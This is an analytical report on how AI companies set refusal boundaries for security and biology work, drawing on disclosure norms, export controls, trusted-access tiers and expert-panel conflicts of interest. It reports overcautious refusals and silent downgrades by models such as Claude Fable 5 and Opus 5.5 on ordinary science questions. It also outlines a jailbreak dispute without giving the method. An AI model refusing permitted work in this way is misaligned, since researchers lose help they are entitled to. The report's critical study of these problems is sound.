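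The Decoder reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had negotiated an embargo of only five days for a Linux flaw. Other people independently found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that open-source projects with a 90-day maximum embargo are "bursting at the seams" with reports. In an earlier message quoted by Greg (2026), Stanley adds that maintainers on these projects also rely on AI tools to write fixes. A model that refused to discuss flaws could therefore slow repairs as well as attacks.

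Finding software flaws faster makes people safer only if someone fixes them. Melissa Hathaway, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), wants governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching before attackers exploit the backlog of unpatched flaws. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software, had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

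### The Wassenaar export controls

Security researchers have had one clear success in changing an official boundary. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which 41 countries then coordinated export licences for weapons and dual-use technology. The Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated new controls on "intrusion software" (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

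The members defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures in order to extract data or make a program follow outside instructions. Exporters would need a licence for products that operated or communicated with such software and for technology used to develop it, but not for the software itself.

The definition was a problem because it described what code does, and a researcher's exploit can do the same thing as a spy's. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials who helped draft the controls never meant them to cover legitimate research. But according to Just Security, the wording did not clearly separate commercial spyware from information about software flaws, or even from self-updating programs.

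The US Commerce Department's 2015 proposal for implementing the Wassenaar controls went further than the agreed text. Researchers might have needed a licence for any exploit they sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected, as did independent researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), a researcher's blog post, argued that the controls, even if governments never enforced them, would discourage people from publishing flaws.

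The department withdrew the proposal, and in March 2016 the United States promised to seek removal of the controls. Two security professionals, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Iain Mulholland of VMware, later advised the US side on reforming them, according to The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*. Moussouris writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that the two attended every technical working group meeting from June 2016 and helped clarify the text. She argues that under the original wording, paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

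In December 2016 the other members refused to narrow the wording, but they agreed a year later. They exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to attacks. They also limited the software controls to products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, and added an exception for updates that a system's owner has authorised. The controls stayed in place, although the United States had set out to remove them. Hinck thought the definition might still cover legitimate tools used for other purposes.

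The researchers' knowledge mattered because they could point to specific work that the text would accidentally obstruct. But large companies, human rights groups and members of Congress from both parties also opposed the controls as written, and the US government had changed its position before Moussouris and Mulholland joined the working group. Political pressure probably got the experts into the group, where they could help improve the wording. Only governments had a vote, and the correction took four years, during which almost every other member put the original controls into national law.

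### Trusted access for security work

The Wassenaar exemptions depend on why someone is sharing an exploit, and AI companies' trusted access schemes for security work similarly depend on who is asking and why. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work but will still review code and patch known flaws.

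*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes how a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and passed the work to a weaker model. The classifier checks files and web search results as well as the user's messages, so material the user never wrote can trigger it. Van de Meer applied for verification the same day.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers. OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

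| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission | Authorised attacks, writing exploits and other offensive tools |
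| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | High-risk testing of those systems |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Code review, incident response, analysis of malicious software |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced authorised testing and controlled research on flaws |

Individuals can therefore qualify for the lower tiers without an employer to vouch for them, whereas the companies' biology schemes rely mainly on institutions. This suits computer security, where independent researchers find many of the flaws. Through its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks these researchers for government identification and a description of their security work, and aims to decide within two days. OpenAI requires a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in.

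The security profession also has some influence over who qualifies for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A testing firm can support its application with a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recognised testing accreditation. The security community created these credentials for its own purposes, and they are better evidence of an applicant's competence than a compliance department is. Anthropic still decides which credentials count, and may reject applicants who meet the criteria.

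Approval leaves many restrictions in place. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose, and its biology safeguards stay on. The company reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion.

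OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. Even on those systems, its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval beyond Red. Requests that seem too ambiguous may still be blocked. If an individual fails verification, support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

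In April, OpenAI described the principle as access that should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect vetting to stop all misuse. The scheme depends on the defenders it admits doing more good than the few attackers who get through do harm.

### The suspension of June 2026

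On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. As in the Wassenaar dispute, the government used export controls, but this order took effect immediately and without public comment.

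Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sy and Hudgins of PBS report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

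*Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two days after the order, 54 security professionals asked the government to withdraw it. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, had equivalent abilities, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports more than a hundred signatories.

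Others were less sympathetic to the company. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security firm, opposed restricting Mythos at that point but told Bloomberg Government that a time for restrictions might come. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for advertising its product as a weapon until a government believed it.

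The available evidence favours the critics of the order, though much of it comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models the company tested could reproduce it. If so, the uplift from that finding was close to zero. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted. The government had published too little for outsiders to judge whether it had a better reason.

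On 26 June officials let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but left the ban on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). They lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The security professionals therefore got the model back with a stricter refusal boundary than the one they had defended. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards. Its account of the settlement does not mention the professionals' letter, and their influence on the settlement is hard to see.

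The dispute also showed that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, or when a government should act on one. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Researchers can submit jailbreaks for review, but Anthropic invited only other companies to help write the scale.

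### Different defaults for different fields

Security researchers and virologists could advise an AI company through much the same procedure, including a set date for reconsidering each restriction. But the two fields would need different defaults for what happens if that date passes without a decision.

In security, the default could follow the 90-day deadline, with a restricted category of requests opening to verified researchers unless the company gave a reason to keep it closed. That would put the burden on the company, much as the threat of publication puts it on a vendor. In biology, a deadline can pass without a vaccine being developed, so a restriction on the most dangerous requests should stay until someone shows that a countermeasure exists or that the original fear was mistaken.

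A default of openness among verified researchers would not require a model to answer everyone. Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor learns about a flaw and can repair it, but when a model privately helps an attacker find one, neither the vendor nor its users learn about it. The norm is therefore a much better argument for giving defenders generous access than for removing the safeguards for the public.

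Profession is also only a rough guide to the right default. A flaw in equipment that owners must physically replace may call for long secrecy, while vaccine developers need data on a spreading virus immediately. A company could instead base the default for each category on how soon defenders could act on the information, which specialists in either field are well placed to estimate.

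## Capture and conflicts of interest

Specialists who estimate how soon defenders could use a piece of information may gain or lose from the answer. The case for involving them assumes, as its third premise, that they would judge without undue self-interest. Testing this premise requires care with the word "capture", which critics often use for any influence they dislike.

### What counts as capture

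The classic account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and benefits most from it. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise, while members of a large public who each lose a little mostly won't. In the early 1930s, for example, US states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railway freight travelled too far for trucks to compete. Virologists are likewise a small group with a lot at stake in an AI refusal boundary on virology, while the public that could catch an escaped pathogen is very large.

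Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars allege capture too easily. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic must therefore show what the public interest required, that the rule moved away from it, and that the industry intended and plausibly caused this. Even the first step is hard for a refusal boundary, because people disagree about how much risk to accept. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, so a weakly captured panel might still be worth having.

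Three other things are easy to confuse with capture.

| | What happens | Example on a virology panel |
|---|---|---|
| Honest influence | Someone with a stake changes a rule by giving good reasons | A virologist shows that a blocked method is in every textbook, and the company unblocks it |
| Conflict of interest | A second interest creates a risk of bias in a judgment | A member votes on a category that covers her own project |
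| Cultural capture | Rule-makers absorb a group's outlook without any pressure | Members who all trained in similar laboratories never ask whether a line of research is worth the risk |
| Capture | A group deliberately and repeatedly moves the rules its way at the public's expense | The company drops critical members until the panel approves whatever it proposes |

This report uses the definition of a conflict of interest from the US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). Under this definition, a member can have a conflict even if she votes fairly, and declaring it tells others about the risk without removing it. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, arguing that regulators more readily accept the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Cultural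 capture can happen without any payment, so a register of financial interests would not reveal it.

### Researchers who want fewer refusals

A virologist whose requests keep being sent to a weaker model has a reason to want a looser boundary, and financial interests can add to it. In 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases announced a network of centres for research on emerging diseases and planned to spend about $82 million over five years. Laboratories that win such grants need to produce results, and a model that answers their questions would help. Some researchers also have commercial ties. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two disputed bird flu studies of 2011, co-founded the vaccine company FluGen and discloses the connection in his papers.

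These facts show an incentive, but they don't show whether anyone judged badly. Kawaoka may have good scientific reasons for believing in his research, and most biologists fund their work with public grants.

Scientists in this field have sometimes disclosed competing interests late. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning theories that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin, and declared no competing interests. One of them, the disease ecologist Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed US research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In June 2021 the journal published an addendum with a much fuller disclosure from Daszak. Readers of the original letter had lacked a fact they needed to weigh it, though the omission doesn't show that the letter was wrong or that its signatories were insincere.

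Medicine provides better evidence that a stake affects judgment. *Variations by Specialty in Physician Ratings* (Kahan, Park and colleagues, 1996) compared how doctors from different specialties rated the appropriateness of medical procedures. Doctors who performed a procedure were more likely to rate it as appropriate than doctors in related specialties or primary care. Income might explain this, but so might experience of the procedure's benefits, or people's tendency to choose specialties they believe in. Virologists might favour virology research for the same mixture of reasons. However, scientists who would benefit from looser rules do not always insist on them. The organisers at Asilomar wanted to return to their own experiments but still accepted strict limits on them.

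### Biosecurity groups and their funders

Biosecurity organisations have the opposite incentive, since donors give more to fight a danger they believe is large. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million over three years. Some of the field's funders also have links to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led that round and had earlier co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute later held a roundtable on AI and biological threats with the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) is based on that roundtable.

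People who fear AI may invest in a company that promises caution and fund biosecurity research for the same reason, without wanting either to serve the other. Donors also tend to choose researchers who already share their worries, which can make a field more alarmed than scientists in general even if no grant changes anyone's mind. This selection effect is closer to Kwak's cultural capture than to the kind Stigler described.

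Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Esvelt wants AI companies to withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. He had been warning about synthetic biology for years, so his view probably did not come from the consulting. But a company could get support for the boundary it wanted, strict or loose, by hiring people who already favoured it.

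The incentive doesn't always favour strictness either. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the biodefence developers whose access OpenAI sponsors, builds screening systems for DNA orders. Its market grows when people take the threat seriously, but its staff need a model that will discuss dangerous sequences. A biosecurity specialist might well want strict limits for the public and generous access for defenders, which is roughly what the AI companies offer.

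### How a company can win over its advisers

An AI company can give scientists things they want. In *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026), Anthropic offered laboratories at universities and non-profit institutes 10,000 one-year seats on its Claude subscriptions. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Before August, most of that support had gone to the biological sciences. In July, Anthropic (2026) offered credits on the same scale for work on rare genetic diseases. The credit programme's rules let Anthropic choose the recipients "in its sole discretion".

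Fable blocked professional biology requests from the recipients of these gifts too, so the gifts do not include what many biologists most want. Even so, a laboratory that hopes to renew its credits may hesitate to publicly criticise the company that provides them.

Anthropic's support for science now extends to organisations that might nominate members for an advisory panel. On 28 October it listed 20 partners in *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), which has a chapter headed "Science funders and societies". The Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were already its founding partners in the life sciences. A scientific society with such a partnership would be negotiating over refusals with a company that supports it. The arrangement has scientific value, and a society could accept the help and still argue hard, but its members could reasonably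 wonder whether the support had softened its position.

Paid evaluation raises a similar problem, because an evaluator can be technically separate from a company and still want to keep it as a client. Anthropic's *Partnerships* announces a September 2026 agreement with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation of advanced AI. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic is also committing $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, while the US government helps decide who may use the company's strongest models.

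Anthropic's commercial interest in biology is also growing. Tech.co's *Anthropic Targets Life Sciences Sector with New Claude Tool* quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, as wanting "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reports that the company had started its own drug discovery programme by July 2026. Anthropic also has a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. The chief executive of the drug company Novartis sits on Anthropic's board, and its customers include Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk.

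These interests could either loosen or tighten the refusal boundary. Drug companies that pay for Claude will want fewer refusals. But a company with its own drug programme could also benefit if outsiders had to use weaker models, as Stigler's industries benefited from rules that kept competitors out. Anthropic's public statements weigh against this second motive. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that the company says it is not competing with drug and biotechnology firms and that the laboratory is "not for drug discovery specifically". There is no public evidence that the drug programme has affected the classifier.

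The closest evidence on how financial ties affect advisers concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied almost 1,400 voting members in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*. Members with financial ties only to the company behind a drug voted for it about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for members without ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. The study was observational, so companies may simply have hired people who already liked their products. But it suggests that an adviser who depends on one AI company is a greater worry than one who works with several.

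Some scientists have spoken out after advising AI companies or testing their models. Esvelt gave the New York Times conversations in which the models of both companies he had advised produced dangerous material, including a recipe from Claude for a new toxin. David Relman, the microbiologist who voted against publishing one of the bird flu papers, tested another chatbot and found that it gave unrequested details of an attack. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Relman considered the safeguards the company then added insufficient. Both men already had strong reputations and secure posts, and a junior researcher who needs the credits would find it harder to speak out.

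### Do the companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics already see the bias in the companies' warnings. In September 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several users whose research could have helped develop biological weapons. Some scientists were sceptical of the report. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether warnings about AI's threat to humanity were a ploy to raise the company's valuation or a distraction from less popular subjects. She concluded in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that the truth was probably "somewhere in the middle". She accepted that AI can help people acquire knowledge faster but pointed out that an attacker still has to grow and handle the pathogen.

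In June, an anonymous biologist made a sharper attack in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist complained that outsiders could not inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims, and instead examined a biology benchmark the company had released. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from a mouse. Another asked which sample was contaminated, but the sample marked as correct showed no trace of the contaminant. If the biologist is right, these errors are embarrassing, but they are only indirect evidence about the biosecurity tests, because the public benchmark measures research skill. The biologist had spent about an hour on the first look and admitted that some of the criticisms might be mistaken. The post also had a declared conflict of interest, because its sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies.

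Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight AI developers and found that the most common biorisk tests were public benchmarks. Models soon reached top scores on them, and it was unclear what those scores implied about actual danger.

The companies' main reply is that waiting for certainty is too dangerous. Anthropic argues that biological risk deserves priority because the consequences would be so severe and the danger is becoming more plausible. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a scientist who asked Claude for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic could tell that the work would take place at a military research institute but not whether anyone intended a weapon. It banned accounts in such cases because missing a real attempt could be disastrous.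 Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and supported its concerns. Their support is informative, but reviewers who see a report before publication are a poor sample of expert opinion, and Anthropic withheld the names and countries that other specialists would need to check the cases.

Critics' reassurances can also go out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that a review by researchers from several universities and companies found no immediate risk in December 2024. By April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. OpenAI was judging its own product, so its conclusion does not settle the argument, but it does mean critics need evidence about current models.

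The charge that Anthropic deliberately exaggerates the threat is unproven. Over-refusal annoys paying customers and sends biologists to competitors, so Anthropic loses business by inflating the threat. But warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. A panel with confidential access to the tests and the blocked cases could judge the claims far better than either side's readers can, as long as Anthropic did not choose every member.

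### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is easy, and a panel can hardly manage conflicts it doesn't know about, but disclosure may not reduce bias. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those secretly paid for high estimates suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough. One explanation is that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. A refusal panel would therefore need to use its register of interests to decide who may vote, as well as to inform readers.

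Recusal keeps people out of decisions in which they have a stake. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict in 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members were recused. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority.

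Strict recusal can also remove the people a panel most needs. Suppose that 40 people in the world know a family of viruses well enough to judge requests about it. If three quarters of them have grants to study those viruses, half receive credits from an AI company, and the two ties are unrelated, only five people have neither. Some of those five will be busy, retired or unwilling. In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers that let experts with conflicts serve on FDA committees, and in 2012 it removed the cap after the agency had struggled to fill seats. A rule that keeps more of this expertise would let a conflicted specialist explain the science and answer questions, then leave before the others discuss and vote.

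**Mixed membership** helps counter shared habits of thought, which disclosure and recusal barely affect. The study of doctors' ratings suggests that a panel made up only of people who perform a procedure will approve it more often than a mixed panel. Adding a clinician, a biosafety officer and a member of the public to a virology panel would bring in different assumptions. But it would also give votes to people who can't follow some of the technical arguments and may defer to the most confident virologist. Whoever chooses the members also has power over the panel, since a company could balance five friendly virologists with five equally friendly biosecurity specialists.

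Random selection would stop the company from hand-picking friendly panel members. Members could be drawn from a list of everyone who meets a published standard, as jurors are. This would not protect against a bias common in the field. If 30 per cent of a large pool shared a bias, they would still form a majority on a random panel of five about one time in six. A random draw from a small field may also miss the only person who understands a particular technique.

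**Pooled funding** stops an evaluator's income from depending on the client's satisfaction, and the evidence for it is unusually good. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. The share of factories that auditors falsely reported as meeting the standard fell by 80 per cent, and the factories then polluted less. Because the reforms were tested as a package, the effect of the pool alone is unknown.

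AI companies could pay into a similar fund for classifier tests and expert panels. But competitors would have to agree on contributions and let an outside body assign reviewers, who would need access to each company's confidential systems. The fund also would not remove the conflict of interest for a scientist whose laboratory gets its computing budget from a contributor, unless research credits went through the fund too.

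Term limits keep members from growing too comfortable with the company, and fixed terms make it harder to remove someone for an unwelcome opinion. When NIH replaced 11 members of the US biosecurity board in 2014, people could suspect a purge partly because NIH could choose the timing. But new members know less, and others usually gain influence as a result. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) surveyed legislators across the United States and found that term limits had shifted power towards governors and their officials. On a refusal panel, power would likely shift to the company's own staff, who would remember how every earlier rule came about. Staggered terms would reduce this loss of experience.

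Publishing dissents makes it harder for a company to present a divided panel as unanimous, but it may also make members more guarded. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) reports that US Federal Reserve policymakers voiced less disagreement in their interest rate meetings after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish the transcripts. Publishing the reasons on each side without names would protect a junior virologist who disagreed with a senior one, or with a company whose credits she used.

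Recusal can be stricter for some tasks than for others. When a panel estimates uplift, it should hear from specialists who have a stake in the subject, publish their ties, and compare their estimates with those of people who have different ties. Recusal can be much stricter for those who decide how much risk to accept, because many more people could do that job.

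## Accountability to refused researchers and to the public

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still make mistakes, and the people harmed need someone who has to answer to them. The fourth premise in the case for involving scientists is that scientists would answer to those people. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An AI company that explains its refusal boundary in a blog post meets only part of this definition, because readers can't make the company answer questions or change anything.

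A virology panel advising an AI company would be firmly accountable to the company, which could question and dismiss it, but only weakly accountable to anyone else. The company's interests differ from those of the researchers it refuses. A scientific society could recall the members it had nominated, but the society would answer mainly to other virologists. If the panel published its advice, refused researchers and the public could criticise it, but they could not impose any consequence.

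Expert advice also makes it less clear who is responsible for a refusal. The company could tell a refused researcher that it had followed the experts, and the experts could reply that the company made the decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The problem would be smaller if the panel put its advice in writing and the company stated which parts it had accepted and why, because the researcher would then know whose reasoning to challenge.

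### Complaints from working scientists

Scientists began complaining about Claude Fable 5 almost as soon as Anthropic released it in June 2026. Claburn (2026) described users' annoyance the next day in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Mike Famulare, principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, complained that the model silently switched to its fallback in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

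People can't ask for an explanation of a refusal they haven't noticed. Anthropic normally tells users when it switches a biology request to a weaker model. It had been less open about some AI and chip work, and Fortune (2026) reports that it changed this after a backlash over silent downgrades. Users had no formal forum and got the change by complaining in public.

In September, Constantinides and Quick (2026) made a more detailed complaint in *Asking open models about molecular biology*. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how saponin helps laboratories find microbes in patient samples. Saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells so that an enzyme can destroy their DNA, which makes the microbes' DNA easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it.

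Quick gave the answer from Opus 5 75 per cent and the best answers from two of the open-weight models 85 per cent. The whole comparison cost $4.59. It covered one question, and Quick both wrote it and marked the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is best. It is better evidence that the refusal prevented no uplift, since anyone could get an equally good answer elsewhere for a few cents.

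Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in fields that trigger the classifier to keep a backup model. Losing customers does hurt a company, but it is a poor substitute for accountability. The company may never learn why a virologist left, and the virologist may move to a model with weaker safeguards.

Outsiders can also measure refusals without the company's help, although the results tend to arrive late. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) studied how Fable 5's filter treated ordinary health questions. They submitted the paper a week after the model's release, and the journal *JMIR AI* accepted it on 11 August, four days after Anthropic announced its corrected classifier.

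### Researchers without the right institution

The companies mainly respond to refused specialists by offering trusted access, but OpenAI's biology schemes rely on institutions to vouch for these specialists. Users of OpenAI's community forum object to this in a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The first poster, who uses the company's tools for genomics and teaching, argues that the scheme will add another barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where laboratories already lack equipment and computing power.

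A virologist in Taiwan describes asking whether the acidity inside infected cells changes as a virus replicates. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the question. The virologist's university has no institutional account to apply through and no budget for one, so researchers there pay for personal subscriptions. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States has the same difficulty, although the student's department pays for the account.

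These posts can't show how common the problem is, because they are anonymous and satisfied users rarely start threads. But the complaint about institutions follows directly from OpenAI's published terms.

The immunology student proposes checking individuals every year, using proof of training, grant numbers, publications and a background check. That would help many researchers in small laboratories, but it would also reproduce part of the inequality. The student notes that background checks are easy for US citizens and apologises to colleagues abroad. A national academy or regional scientific society could vouch for researchers whom an American company finds hard to check. The company would then have to decide which societies to trust, and some may not be independent of their governments.

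A panel would need members from the places where refusals are hardest to get around in order to notice any of this. Individuals would also need a right of appeal, like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for disputed data classifications.

### The bans Anthropic reported in September 2026

A ban is harsher than a refusal because it ends a scientist's access altogether. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which the company banned accounts that working scientists had used for biology research.

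| Research | What Claude did | What concerned Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents | Planned work at a military institute, and a platform that hid its users' location |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Older, weaker models gave mostly clerical help over thousands of messages | A potential pandemic virus, and access from an unsupported region through US servers |
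| Studying how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Dual-use findings, and a reseller serving more than a dozen customers |
| Cataloguing venom toxins and designing new ones | Helped build the catalogue and the design software | State support, and toxins related to some under export control |
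| Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with the designs and co-wrote progress reports | A national research programme, and instructions to keep the toxins' identities vague |

All five involved ways around Anthropic's rules on where people may use its models. In the venom and toxin cases, a breach of those rules is the only reason Anthropic gives for the ban. Its classifier had let most of that work through by design, because it targets help that would give novices access to known weapons. The classifier also let the orthopoxvirus application through because the research aimed to weaken the virus, but Anthropic worried that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

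Anthropic acknowledges that it knows little about the scientists' aims and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them. The research also had plausible benefits. The venom project, for example, sought painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, and says the cases do not show that Claude is adding to an imminent biological threat.

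Outside specialists pointed to innocent explanations. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who points out that the pathogens are current public health threats and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Koblentz accepts that concealment can indicate a weapons programme, but says the scientists may just have wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around a regional block.

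An outside panel could have helped Anthropic separate its concerns about biological misuse from violations of its regional rules. Virologists could have judged whether the planned chikungunya mutations were likely to make the virus more dangerous, and whether researchers often write vague progress reports to protect unpublished results. They would have had no special expertise in the regional rules. If the panel had found a project harmless, Anthropic could still have banned the researcher for using Claude from a country where its rules prohibit it, but it would have had less reason to describe the case under biological misuse.

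The number of cases would also have been small enough for people to review every serious ban. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If each took ten hours to assess, two or three full-time reviewers could keep up.

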